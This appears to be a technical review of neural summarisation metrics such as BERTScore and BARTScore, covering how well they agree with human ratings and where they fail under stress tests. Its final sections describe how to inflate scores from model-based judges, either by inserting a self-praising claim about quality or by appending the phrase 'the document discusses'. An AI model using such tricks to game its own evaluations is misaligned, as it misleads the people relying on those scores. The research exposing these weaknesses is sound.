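One strength of the method is that it scores the fair paraphrase well above the sentence with the wrong city, because "Berlin" alone has a log-probability of −10.34. Thompson and Post also report each version's cosine similarity to the reference using LASER, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. By that measure the sentence with the wrong city scores higher than the paraphrase, 0.957 to 0.918, because the false name barely changes the vector.

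The sentence in the last row is true and easy to understand, but it lacks two small words and scores lower than the one with the wrong city. Rewording also lowers the score. Summed over all tokens, the paraphrase scores about 3.2 lower than the exact copy, and the sentence with the wrong city about 10.3 lower. In a longer text, four harmless rewordings of that kind would lower the total more than one false city would. Prism's designers deliberately chose a model that favours copies, so the penalty for rewording may be smaller with BART, particularly after training on paraphrases.

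Lu and colleagues give BARTScore's token scores for the candidate "Jerry went to the bookstore happily with friend Friday", scored against the reference "Mike goes to the bookstore with my friend on Thursday". "Jerry" gets −15.90. When they replace it with "Mike", the correct name still gets −4.44, hardly better than the false "Friday" at −4.82, because a sentence can start in many ways and its first word is hard to predict. "Happily", which the reference doesn't support, gets −13.21, a much larger penalty than the wrong day gets. The size of a token's penalty is therefore a poor guide to how much the error matters to a reader.

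Lu and colleagues tried to correct this with a version called BARTScore++. It finds the token with the lowest probability, tries inserting a word before it, deleting it or replacing it, and keeps the edit that gives the best BARTScore. It repeats this a fixed number of times. The gain in score from the original candidate to the repaired one measures "explicit" errors, such as wrong names. The remaining gap between the repaired candidate's score and that of a perfect copy of the reference measures "implicit" errors, such as awkward grammar. The final score weights the two kinds separately.

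If both weights are 1, the result is the ordinary BARTScore minus a constant for each reference, so any benefit must come from weighting the two kinds of error differently. On summaries, the average correlation with human ratings across three datasets rose only slightly, from 0.513 to 0.517. The program also uses BART both to find errors and to check the corrections, so it may never try to correct a false detail to which BART assigns a high probability.

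### Prism, T5Score and GPTScore

Prism graded text by probability before BARTScore did. Thompson and Post trained a model of about 745 million parameters to translate between 39 languages, then used it to "translate" from a language into itself, such as Czech to Czech. They wanted a model that would rate an exact copy of the reference highest, since even small changes of wording can alter the meaning. A model trained on ParaBank 2 was less suitable because it rated its own paraphrases above copies, and those paraphrases occasionally changed the meaning. Prism's standard score is the average of the reference-to-output and output-to-reference scores, a combination that Yuan and colleagues later called the F score.

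BARTScore uses the same calculation but replaces the specially trained translator with a general model that anyone could download. Yuan and colleagues argue that this also lets the method be used more widely. Scoring with a paraphraser relies on the two texts having the same meaning, and a summary never has the same meaning as the full article.

T5Score, by Qin, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *T5Score*, keeps the average log-probability and the directions, but uses mT5, a multilingual model. Training has two stages. In the first, mT5 learns to produce translations and paraphrases from their originals. The second, which is optional, uses pairs of outputs that humans have rated. If f is the average log-probability, training reduces this loss:

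loss = max(0, f(worse) − f(better) + α × rating gap)

The loss is zero only when the better text is ahead by a margin, scaled by the constant α, that grows with the gap between the human ratings. This addresses a weakness of BARTScore, whose training does not connect probability with human opinion. However, the ratings in the second stage were of translations. When Qin and colleagues tested T5Score on summaries in several languages, the version without that stage agreed better with human raters, so training on ratings for one task can make a model agree less with raters on another.

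*GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) also sums log-probabilities with equal weights, but adds an instruction. It grades fluency by instructing the model to generate a fluent and grammatical summary of the article, then calculating how probable the candidate summary is as a response. A different instruction gives a score for coverage or factual accuracy. This is meant to avoid using one number for several qualities, and it needs no further training. Fu and colleagues tried it with 19 models, ranging from 80 million to 175 billion parameters.

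The instruction changes the context, but the program still scores the same candidate tokens. A "fluency" score and an "accuracy" score differ only as much as their instructions change the model's probabilities. The effect seems modest. Averaged over the models, adding the instruction raised the correlation with SummEval's coherence ratings from 0.380 to 0.402.

More recent work has started to change the formula as well as the model. Wang, Larionov and colleagues (2025), in *ContrastScore*, argue that scores from a single model can favour fluent text over accurate text. They use two models, a stronger "expert" and a weaker "amateur", and subtract part of the amateur's probability from the expert's:

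ContrastScore = Σₜ log |p_expert(yₜ) − γ × p_amateur(yₜ)|

The constant γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 0.5 and the expert gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.6. If the amateur also gives the first token 0.6, the difference is 0.3. If it gives the second only 0.2, the difference is 0.5. A stock phrase that even a weak model can predict therefore scores lower than a word that takes a better model to predict. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the difference, a token with zero probability under the expert still gets credit if the amateur gives it a high probability, an odd side effect that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

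Researchers still use plain probability scores as a baseline. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes one based on Qwen2.5-7B, a newer and much larger model than BART. In the paper's formula, the probability of each token depends only on the earlier words of the text, not on the source. The score was still the strongest signal for coherence in the paper's SummEval tests, and the new method the paper proposes added little to it. This makes sense because a reader can largely judge coherence without seeing the article, but a score computed without the article cannot check whether a date in the summary matches it.

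Liu and colleagues also object to reducing a text to a single number, because two summaries can get similar scores even when only one has a serious local error. Their method hides different proportions of the words and measures how hard it is for a model to restore them, which gives each text a list of scores instead of one average. Combining part of that list with the plain probability score and a prompted Qwen judge raised the correlation with human ratings of relevance to 0.364, from 0.307 for the judge alone.

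## How well the two scores agree with human judges

Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore with human ratings of translations and image captions, but not of summaries. Yuan and colleagues tested both BARTScore and BERTScore on the same summarisation data, so their paper is the better source for comparing the two. The earlier results matter mainly because they show how much BERTScore's agreement with people varies between tasks.

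### Translations and captions

The translation test used WMT18, a 2018 collection of human ratings covering 149 systems in 14 language pairs. BLEU already ranked whole systems well, so BERTScore had little room to improve on it. For German to English, BLEU's Pearson correlation with the human ranking was 0.971, and BERTScore's F1 reached 0.999. BERTScore's advantage over BLEU was larger for single sentences, where the Kendall correlation rose from 0.415 to 0.550 for German to English and from 0.178 to 0.264 for Chinese to English.

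Comparing only a few systems could distort the correlations. Among the five Turkish-to-English systems, BERTScore's F1 had a correlation of 0.499 with human judgments, below BLEU's 0.657. Its precision had a correlation of 0.791 and its recall 0.054. Zhang and colleagues also built 10,000 artificial systems by taking each sentence at random from one of the real systems, and F1's correlation rose to 0.760.

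The BERTScore paper tested captions using 12 entries to a 2015 competition, and correlated each metric with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human's. BERTScore's recall had a correlation of 0.888, but the recommended F1 had only 0.322, and the correlation for precision was slightly negative. CHRF++, which mostly counts matching runs of characters, had a correlation of 0.702. A good result for one version of BERTScore on one task is therefore weak evidence about another version on another task. Summaries also differ from both translations and captions in that they must leave out most of the source.

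### Summaries in SummEval and REALSumm

Yuan and colleagues used SummEval, which has four ratings per summary, and REALSumm, which has 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and summaries from 25 systems. They call SummEval's consistency rating "factuality" and its relevance rating "informativeness". The table gives Spearman correlations with the human scores, which for REALSumm measure how much of the reference's content a summary covers.

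| | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Plain BARTScore | BARTScore trained on CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: coherence | 0.167 | 0.284 | 0.322 | 0.448 |
| SummEval: factuality | 0.160 | 0.110 | 0.311 | 0.382 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.115 | 0.193 | 0.248 | 0.356 |
| SummEval: informativeness | 0.326 | 0.312 | 0.264 | 0.356 |
| REALSumm: coverage | 0.498 | 0.440 | 0.441 | 0.475 |

BERTScore agrees with human judges more than word counting does on coherence and fluency, but slightly less on the three rows about content. The content result is surprising because BERTScore was designed to recognise the same meaning in different words.

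The trained BARTScore leads on all four SummEval ratings, but it scores each summary given the article, while ROUGE and BERTScore normally compare the summary with a reference. SummEval's experts thought poorly of those references, so some of BARTScore's lead may come from using the article rather than from using probabilities. On REALSumm, where BARTScore, like the other two, uses the reference, ROUGE-1 beats it. Adding prompts raises BARTScore to 0.488, still below ROUGE-1's 0.498.

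Yuan and colleagues report that BARTScore did best in 16 of 22 test settings, which cover translation and turning data into sentences as well as summarisation. That count uses the best of several BARTScore versions in each setting. On SummEval, the version trained on paraphrases was best for factuality (0.401), the version with prompts was best for informativeness (0.368), and the version trained only on CNN/DailyMail was best for coherence. Someone with new summaries and no human ratings has to choose a version in advance, and can expect somewhat lower agreement with human judges than the best figures.

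### Detecting factual errors

Yuan and colleagues' most impressive result is on Rank19, a set of 373 source sentences, each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. BARTScore trained on CNN/DailyMail scored the correct sentence higher 83.6% of the time, while people picked the correct sentence 83.9% of the time. The figure was 71.3% for BERTScore and 56.8% for ROUGE-1, compared with 50% for guessing.

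The BARTScore paper also reports results on two sets of summaries in which people had marked each sentence as correct or not. On 235 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, the Pearson correlation was 0.735 for the trained BARTScore and 0.576 for BERTScore. On 239 XSum summaries, it was 0.184 for the trained BARTScore and 0.024 for BERTScore. The 0.184 was the highest of any metric tested, including one designed to detect factual errors by asking questions about the summary (0.175).

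One possible reason for the near-zero correlation on XSum is that a BART model wrote all 239 summaries. A close relative of the evaluator model therefore assigned a high enough probability to any false statement in them to generate it. That can't be the whole explanation, since ROUGE-1 doesn't use a language model and its correlation was −0.008. XSum summaries also reword their source articles much more, and their errors may be subtler. Whatever the cause, BARTScore gave almost no guidance on whether a one-sentence summary of a BBC article was true, even though it nearly matches people at choosing between two short sentences.

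### Training the evaluator model on CNN/DailyMail

SummEval, REALSumm and the easier of the two factuality sets all consist of summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, and the best version of BARTScore was trained to summarise on the same collection. This training raised the correlation in every row of the table above, but the gain may partly reflect familiarity with the style of that collection's summaries rather than better measurement of quality.

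One result suggests that familiarity with the news collection matters. Yuan and colleagues also tested 60 articles from Newsroom, a different collection, with summaries by seven systems. Training on CNN/DailyMail slightly lowered all four correlations there, for example from 0.679 to 0.653 for coherence. But they explain the drop by saying that the seven systems differ so clearly in quality that BARTScore already ranks them well without this training.

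Other results suggest that the model learned something more general. The same training raised the XSum correlation from 0.009 to 0.184 and the average correlation for translations into English from 0.281 to 0.317. It also helped with sentences generated from data about hotels and restaurants, which don't resemble news bullet points. So the benefit is probably real but larger on CNN/DailyMail than elsewhere. The SummEval figures probably overstate how well the metric agrees with human judges on other kinds of text.

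Yuan and colleagues looked for bias by comparing BARTScore's ranking of 24 REALSumm systems with the human ranking. Ten were extractive systems, which copy whole sentences from the article, and 14 were abstractive systems, which write their own. BARTScore was much better at telling good systems from bad among the abstractive ones than among the extractive ones. Yuan and colleagues expect this to matter less as extractive systems go out of use. It is still a reason for caution when comparing the two kinds on one scale.

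### Shared topic or shared information

A metric's correlation with human judgements does not show what the metric responds to. Deutsch and Roth (2021) investigated this by analysing ROUGE-1 and BERTScore scores in *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*.

The Norby reference is "The council will close Mill Road bridge for six weeks for repairs". A new candidate, "Shopkeepers wanted the council to delay repairs to Mill Road bridge", is true and on topic but contains none of the reference's news. It still matches 6 of the reference's 12 words, only one fewer than candidate A, the fair paraphrase.

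Deutsch and Roth treated ROUGE-1 and BERTScore as lists of matched tokens. Each match has a weight, which is 1 in ROUGE-1 and the cosine similarity in BERTScore. The score is the total weight divided by the number of tokens, so one can calculate what share of it comes from a given kind of match.

One analysis used data from the 2008 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), where 58 systems had each summarised 48 groups of news articles. Experts had marked which phrases in the summaries and references expressed the same information. On average, matches between phrases with the same information made up 25% of the ROUGE-1 score and 15% of BERTScore. For 83% of the summaries, less than a quarter of BERTScore came from such matches.

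The second analysis sorted the matches by grammar. Matching nouns, names, verbs and other keywords counted as topic. A match counted as information only if a verb matched along with its subject or object, as in "council" and "close".

| Share of the score from | ROUGE-1, TAC | BERTScore, TAC | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | BERTScore, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic words | 70.6% | 57.9% | 75.0% | 59.2% |
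| Verbs matched with their subject or object | 2.2% | 0.9% | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| Very common words such as "the" | 54.6% | 32.4% | 48.4% | 28.7% |

The shares overlap because one match can belong to several groups. Deutsch and Roth conclude that both scores mostly measure whether two summaries discuss the same topic.

The figures of 0.9% and 3.2% make the case look stronger than it is. The authors acknowledge that their grammatical test misses information in phrases such as "the Turkish journalist". Using shares of the total score is also a problem because BERTScore matches every token with another, however poor the match, so almost any candidate receives a large part of the score. That part cannot make one candidate rank above another, but it increases the total and so reduces the share that comes from information.

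A third experiment avoids this problem by comparing how the scores vary between summaries. BERTScore had a summary-level Pearson correlation of 0.74 with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, but only 0.59 with the experts' count of shared information. ROUGE-1 also had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' count, so on these data BERTScore measured shared information no better than word counting did. QAEval, which turns the reference into questions and tries to answer them from the candidate, correlated about equally with ROUGE-1 (0.59) and the experts' count (0.57), and 42% of its score came from shared information.

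Deutsch and Roth calculated ROUGE using only the words in noun phrases. For whole systems, this version had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of overall usefulness, compared with 0.80 for ordinary ROUGE. But the list "the council, Mill Road bridge, six weeks, repairs" would get a perfect score if those were the noun phrases in the reference summary. The metric correlates well with human ratings only because ordinary summarisers don't produce lists of nouns. The correlations for BERTScore and BARTScore likewise come from systems that mostly weren't built to raise either score.

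### How precise the correlations are

In 2021, Deutsch and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in these correlations by repeatedly resampling the rated data and recalculating the correlation. They resampled both the articles and the systems, because later users of a metric will apply it to different articles and systems. When they resampled only the articles, the 95% intervals for QAEval's system-level correlation contained the correlation in held-out data only about 70% of the time on SummEval and REALSumm. By resampling both, they estimated that ROUGE-2 might put between 9% and 54% of SummEval's system pairs in the wrong order.

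Two metrics can have wide confidence intervals and still differ reliably, because both are tested on the same articles, hard or easy. When Deutsch and colleagues tested the differences directly, BERTScore was significantly better at ranking individual summaries on SummEval and the TAC data than the other metrics they tested, which did not include BARTScore. On REALSumm, the ROUGE variants were competitive. SummEval's summaries were drawn at random, while REALSumm's were picked to cover a spread of high and low automatic scores, so Deutsch and colleagues think SummEval is closer to real use. Gehrmann and colleagues reviewed these and other studies in 2023 and found no clear advantage for embedding-based metrics over ROUGE in scoring summaries.

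Human rankings also change with the sample. Deutsch and colleagues (2022) estimated that if people rated summaries of two different random sets of 100 articles, the two rankings of the same systems would have a tau of at most about 0.8 to 0.85. Scoring each system on all 11,490 test articles, as researchers do in practice, made the automatic rankings almost constant. It narrowed the confidence intervals for the correlations by 51% on SummEval but only 16% on REALSumm, because the human rankings still varied.

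Even a precise correlation depends on which systems are in the sample. Suppose there are eight good summarisers and eight bad ones, and a metric always ranks a good one above a bad one but orders each group at random. Of the 120 possible pairs, 64 contain one of each kind and are ranked correctly. Half of the other 56 are ranked correctly by chance. Tau is then (92 − 28) / 120 = 0.53, which is respectable even though the metric is useless for choosing among the good systems.

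### RoSE and closely matched systems

To get firmer evidence, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues built a larger benchmark, RoSE, described in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022). It has about 22,000 rated summaries by recent systems, covering CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations. The team split each reference summary into single facts, and crowd workers marked whether each fact appeared in the candidate. This simple yes-or-no task produced agreement between workers of 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Earlier benchmarks had lower agreement, with 0.66 for REALSumm and 0.49 for SummEval's crowd workers.

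The table gives Kendall's tau for whole systems, then for single summaries. G-Eval-4 is a judge that uses the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with written instructions.

| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.79 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.29 | 0.93 / 0.44 |
| BERTScore | 0.52 / 0.45 | 0.57 / 0.28 | 0.86 / 0.42 |
| BARTScore | 0.73 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.28 | 0.93 / 0.43 |
| G-Eval-4 | 0.78 / 0.27 | 0.69 / 0.19 | 0.93 / 0.41 |

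Neither model-based metric beats ROUGE-1 anywhere in the table. For single summaries, the three metrics perform almost equally well. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.45 means that a metric orders about 72 pairs in 100 as the human judges do, and 0.28 means 64. At the system level, XSum and SAMSum have only eight systems each, so a difference of a few pairs changes tau a lot. On XSum, BERTScore's tau of 0.57 means it orders 22 of 28 pairs correctly, and BARTScore's 0.71 means 24. The gap is more substantial on CNN/DailyMail, where BERTScore orders 50 of 66 pairs correctly, BARTScore 57 and ROUGE-1 59.

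Liu and colleagues then sorted the 66 CNN/DailyMail pairs by the gap between their human scores. All three metrics ordered the 11 pairs with the widest gaps correctly. On the 11 pairs with the narrowest gaps, each was right about half the time. Deutsch and colleagues had already found in 2022 that BERTScore's correlation, like ROUGE's, dropped sharply for systems with similar scores.

### What the raters are asked

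For 100 of the CNN/DailyMail articles, Liu and colleagues collected three more sets of human ratings of the same summaries. In the first, people compared each summary with the reference. In the second, they judged it against the article, and in the third, they rated how much they liked it without having read the article.

BERTScore and BARTScore agreed fairly well with human judges when the judges rated summaries against the reference, with system-level taus of 0.78 and 0.66 respectively. When judges rated the same summaries against the article, both metrics had a tau of −0.18, slightly worse than chance, although their scores were unchanged.

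The ratings made against the article are suspect, so they are weak evidence that the metrics fail readers, who care about the article rather than a reference summary. At the system level, these ratings correlated at 0.93 with ratings from people who had not seen the article, and at 0.88 with summary length. Raters may have been rewarding longer, more pleasing text regardless of what the article said. Liu and colleagues therefore prefer the fact-by-fact scores for testing reference-based metrics. That choice makes the test fairer, but it assumes that the reference contains the right facts, which is often doubtful on CNN/DailyMail.

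### Summaries by large language models

The problem became acute when summarisers stopped imitating the references. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared GPT-3, which followed a one-line instruction, with T0 and with BRIO, then the leading system trained on the standard datasets. They used 100 articles each from CNN and the BBC, all too recent to have been in the models' training data, and three people chose the best and worst summary of each article.

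People strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of earlier leading systems, even though GPT-3 scored about 7 ROUGE-L points lower on average. Researchers already knew that small differences in ROUGE or BERTScore were unreliable, but they had generally trusted gaps of 5 ROUGE points or more. Goyal and colleagues concluded that neither reference-based nor reference-free metrics could reliably evaluate GPT-3's summaries.

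GPT-3 also came first in Liu and colleagues' study when people judged summaries against the article, scoring 3.76 out of 5 to BRIO's 3.49. But it came last of four systems when people compared summaries with the reference, and its summaries contained only 27% of the reference's facts, against 43% for BRIO's. People also liked GPT-3's summaries best when they hadn't read the article, so some of their preference was for the writing. GPT-3's summaries were on average as long as BART's, which scored lower, so length doesn't explain the preference. The metrics correctly showed that GPT-3's summaries were unlike the references, but it was a mistake to treat that as a measure of quality.

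Large language models are also used to judge summaries. In RoSE, G-Eval-4 was close to ROUGE-1 at ranking systems but clearly worse at scoring individual news summaries. The test measured agreement with references, which suits ROUGE, and G-Eval-4 used a 2023 model that newer ones have long since overtaken. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the better scores that such judges had achieved on SummEval, whose ratings had been public for years. The 2024 paper *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* used RoSE partly because OpenAI's models were very unlikely to have seen its ratings in training.

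### Where the two metrics stand

The main evidence for BERTScore and BARTScore is old. SummEval, REALSumm and most of RoSE contain summaries by systems that appeared before large language models became the standard tool for summarisation. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, from 2026, still tested its new scores on SummEval. The GPT-3 study is closer to present conditions, and its results are unfavourable to reference-based metrics in general. None of these figures measures how well either score ranks two summaries by current models, which are likely to be fluent and close in quality.

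A results table that lists both BERTScore and BARTScore may not be using two different methods. Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, scored 13 methods for summarising British companies' annual reports, including T5 and BART. They report that BERTScore and BARTScore agreed closely with each other but not with ROUGE.

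That agreement is probably less informative than it sounds. The paper reports BARTScores from 0.565 to 0.830, but BARTScore is an average log-probability, which cannot be above zero. Zmandar and colleagues also say they used BART to compute embeddings. Their "BARTScore" therefore looks like BERTScore with a different evaluator model, in which case close agreement is to be expected.

The study includes no human ratings, which are left for future work. ROUGE-2 and BERTScore rank two of the methods differently. Copying the first 1,000 words of a report scores 0.307 on ROUGE-2 and 0.774 on BERTScore, while an older statistical method of picking sentences scores 0.140 and 0.782. A 1,000-word summary is too long for the RoBERTa model used here, so BERTScore may have compared only its opening part. Without readers' judgements, these numbers cannot show which method gives an investor the better summary.

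## What happens to the scores when summaries are deliberately damaged

Correlation studies depend on the mistakes real summarisers happen to make. A damage test starts from a sound summary and adds one known fault, so any change in the score comes from that fault. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a wide range of these tests on BERTScore and BARTScore in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*.

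### How the stress test works

To test metrics on summaries, He and colleagues used 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Each article has its original reference summary, typically three sentences long, and ten more that people wrote later. The team treated the original summary as the candidate and the other ten as references. They scored the intact candidates, damaged them all in the same way and scored them again. A metric fails the test if its average score doesn't drop.

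Most kinds of damage come in several strengths, and the score should keep falling as the damage increases. For example, cutting off 20% of a summary should lower the score more than cutting off 10%.

Ten of the tests damage fluency, for example by removing articles or swapping neighbouring words. Eight damage consistency, for example by negating sentences, exchanging names or adding an irrelevant sentence. Other tests target known weaknesses of language models, including self-preference.

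The metrics passed most of the tests, and neither BERTScore nor BARTScore failed on negation, exchanged names or irrelevant sentences. The summary metrics also handled a random string of common four-word phrases, which GPT-2 rated as far more probable than real paragraphs. He and colleagues think this is because the string has so little to do with the source or the reference.

A metric passes if damaging the summaries lowers its average score even slightly, so it can pass the negation test and still score a negated summary above an accurate paraphrase.

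The table shows the main failures on summaries. The BARTScore entries cover two versions, one trained on CNN/DailyMail and one trained further on paraphrases.

| Damage | Scores that failed | Scores that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off the end | BERTScore precision and F1; BARTScore precision, F and faithfulness; ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | BERTScore recall; BARTScore recall |
| Submitting the whole article | BERTScore recall; BARTScore recall, F and faithfulness | BERTScore precision and F1; BARTScore precision |
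| Repeating the last four words | All BARTScore directions | BERTScore |
| Switching sentences | BARTScore recall | BERTScore; other BARTScore directions |
| Wrong punctuation | BARTScore recall; ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | BERTScore; other BARTScore directions |

BARTScore's recall direction, which does not score the candidate's own wording, also failed several tests that removed small words such as prepositions. Its failure on switched sentences is weaker evidence against it, because many CNN/DailyMail references are bullet points run together, and some of those can be reordered without much harm.

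BERTScore passed the switching test even though its formula has no term for sentence order. The embeddings must have changed enough to lower the average, but passing this test doesn't show that BERTScore measures coherence well.

### Why cutting off the end can leave the score unchanged

Truncated summaries stop mid-sentence and lose information, but BERTScore's F1 did not fall as it should have. An invented example shows how this can happen.

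Suppose a candidate summary has three sentences of ten tokens each. The 20 tokens in the first two sentences have an average best similarity of 0.92 to the reference, and the ten in the last sentence average 0.80. Precision, the average over all 30 tokens, is 0.88. Deleting the last sentence raises precision to 0.92 because it removes the tokens that matched worst.

Recall, by contrast, falls. Suppose it also starts at 0.88, and that ten of the reference's 30 tokens had their best match in the deleted sentence. Their best remaining matches score 0.105 lower on average, so recall falls by 0.035 to 0.845. F1 stays at 0.88, although a third of the summary is missing.

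He et al. found this pattern in the real scores, where precision rose as recall fell. They suggest that different summaries of one article tend to agree more at the beginning than at the end. Their results on single translated sentences fit this explanation. The candidate and the reference differed by only a few tokens, so even the words lost from the end had close counterparts in the reference, and every metric passed.

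BARTScore's faithfulness direction has a similar weakness. If the first 40 tokens of a summary have an average log-probability of −1.2 and the last 20 have an average of −1.7, the summary's score is −1.37. Cutting the last 20 tokens raises the score to −1.2.

He et al. advise reporting precision, recall and F1 separately, or giving recall more weight in the combined score. A standard way to give recall more weight is the F2 score, 5PR / (4P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. In the example above, F2 falls from 0.88 to 0.86, so it reflects the loss. However, giving recall more weight also brings the score closer to one that rewards copying the whole article.

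### Copying the article and repeating a phrase

When He et al. submitted each article as its own summary, BERTScore's recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332, because a longer text offers more possible matches for each word in the reference. But precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177, and F1 fell from 0.223 to 0.065. These must be rescaled scores.

In the faithfulness direction, the version of BARTScore trained on CNN/DailyMail gave the human summaries −1.376 and the copied articles −0.368. The geometric mean probability of a token therefore rose from about 0.25 to 0.69. Every copied statement is faithful to the article, so the higher score is a fault only if people read it as a grade for the whole summary. Yuan and colleagues did compare scores in this direction with all four of SummEval's human ratings.

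Adding the log-probabilities instead of averaging them would penalise the copied article, whose score then falls from −82.95 to −166.25. But a sum also favours summaries that are too short. He et al. recommend a check outside the metric, such as rejecting candidates that are too long or too similar to the source.

For the repetition test, the team added copies of the summary's last four words to its end. The same faithfulness score fell from −1.376 to −1.486 with ten copies, but rose to −1.224 with 20 and −1.091 with 30. The early copies are hard to predict, so they lower the average. After many repetitions, the next copy is easy for a language model to predict, and its tokens raise the average. When BART had the reference as input instead of the article, ten copies were enough to raise the score from −2.718 to −2.122.

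BERTScore may have passed this test partly because the repeated phrase came from the end of the summary. Endings tend to match the references poorly, so extra copies of one would lower precision. Repeating a phrase from the first sentence might have had a different result, because BERTScore can match any number of repeated words to the same word in the reference.

### Small edits that change the meaning

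*A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) used a stricter test than checking whether the average score drops. Each German sentence had two correct English translations and one or two incorrect ones. To pass, BERTScore had to score one correct translation above every incorrect one, using the other correct translation as the reference.

BERTScore scored the correct translation above every incorrect one in 75.5% of the examples, and BLEU did so in 36.2%. BLEU did no better than guessing, which would succeed about 38% of the time because 71% of the examples had two incorrect translations. BERTScore got every example with an ambiguous word or a fixed expression right, because mistakes in these usually produce an obviously wrong word. It got only 42.9% right for function words, such as prepositions, and 40% for punctuation. These figures are rough, because some categories may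 have had as few as five examples.

Hanna and Bojar conclude that BERTScore detects wrong content words but is less sensitive to small errors, especially when the candidate otherwise resembles the reference.

Negation also depends on small words. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews earlier studies in which BERTScore and similar metrics gave lower scores for other kinds of damage but still gave negated sentences fairly high scores. One likely reason is that BERT itself can ignore negation. In a 2020 experiment by Ettinger, BERT had to fill in the category something belongs to, and it gave the same answer whether or not the sentence contained "not". The fairly high scores for negated sentences are compatible with the pass in the stress test, where any fall in the average was enough.

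Reversed opinions cause similar trouble in translation. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) compared translations that kept the writer's sentiment with translations that seriously distorted it. For text translated from Arabic and Spanish, the two groups' average BERTScores were only 8 points apart. Nonsense translations scored far lower, so BERTScore detected ruined text more easily than fluent text with the wrong sentiment.

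*FinNuE*, the 2025 test with financial sentences, changed only the numbers. "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20% get a BERTScore of 0.97. In the easiest setting, BERTScore compared two altered sentences with the original and had to score the one with the smaller change in its number higher. It succeeded 92% of the time when the changes were random, and 83% when they followed rules such as adding a decimal place or shifting a date. A version of BERT trained on financial documents did no better overall.

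When the two changed numbers came from different sentences, accuracy on the rule-based changes fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. *FinNuE* treats this as near-complete failure, but a summary metric rarely has to make this kind of comparison, because two candidates for the same article normally share a reference. The settings with 83% and 92% accuracy are closer to normal use, but they are too easy because they never compare a wrong number with a correct but reworded sentence.

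Averaging over a whole test set can also hide such errors. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) replaced every "woman" in a set of human image captions with "man". The average BERTScore fell from 0.551 to 0.549. "Woman" made up only 0.54% of the words, and replacing a similar share of rare words with a blank marker lowered the score by about the same amount. The swap did affect BERTScore, but it changed too few words to move the average much. A summariser that always made this mistake would therefore lose very little in its average score.

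The same study has a result in BERTScore's favour. Caglayan and colleagues blanked out every article "a" in the captions and, in a separate test, an equal number of random content words. BLEU fell further without the articles (to 9.2) than without the content words (to 13.6). BERTScore fell further without the content words (to 0.413) than without the articles (to 0.480), which is closer to what a reader would want.

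On long financial summaries, word counting detected damage more reliably than the neural metrics. Zmandar and colleagues took annual-report summaries written by a small T5 model and changed them at regular intervals. The table shows the percentage of times each metric scored the original strictly higher than the changed version.

| Damage | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | "BARTScore" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
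| Dropping words | 82.6 | 95.8 | 60.8 | 63.6 |
| Swapping neighbouring words | 0 | 100 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| Replacing words with BERT's guesses | 98.2 | 99.0 | 66.8 | 65.6 |

ROUGE-1 scores 0 on swapped words because it ignores word order and so rates the original and damaged summaries equally. The neural metrics are not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but the comparison favours ROUGE because the references are passages taken directly from the reports, and the summariser predicts where such a passage starts and copies from there. Almost any edit therefore breaks an exact match. "BARTScore" is in quotation marks because the paper's version is probably BERTScore with a different evaluator model.

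Zmandar and colleagues conclude that ROUGE suits copied summaries and neural metrics suit reworded ones. Their test supports the claim about ROUGE, but it included no reworded summaries, so it did not test the claim about neural metrics.

A metric's score should also stay steady when an edit does no harm, but few of these tests check that. In *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text*, Sun and colleagues (2022) found that some metrics are not robust to differences in dialect, so a summary might lose points for the variety of English it uses. In *Layer or Representation Space*, Vu, Moosavi and Eger (2022) warn that good agreement with human ratings on the usual benchmarks may not carry over to noisy text or unfamiliar subjects, because those benchmarks resemble the text on which the embeddings were trained.

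### Sentences that raise a score without adding information

UniEval, another neural metric, scores a summary by the probability that a T5 model answers "Yes" to questions such as "Is this a coherent summary?" He et al. replaced every summary with the same text, stating only that the summary was coherent, consistent and relevant. This text contained nothing from the articles, but it scored 0.905 overall, against 0.864 for the human summaries.

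Even a text stating that it was not coherent, consistent or relevant scored 0.813, while a real summary of a different article scored 0.563. Putting the positive claim in front of that unrelated summary raised its score to 0.666. He and colleagues suspect that T5 tends to give answers consistent with the text before them.

ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 for the human summaries to 0.126 for the boast. Counting shared words is crude, but it detected the trick because a claim about quality shares few words with a news summary. When one score rises and a different kind of metric falls sharply, someone should read the summaries.

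A few empty words added to a real summary are harder to notice. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for word pairs that were common in summaries with high factuality scores and used them to choose the phrase "the document discusses". Adding a fixed phrase like this to the end of a summary raised its scores on several specialised factuality metrics by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. Such a phrase on its own scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries.

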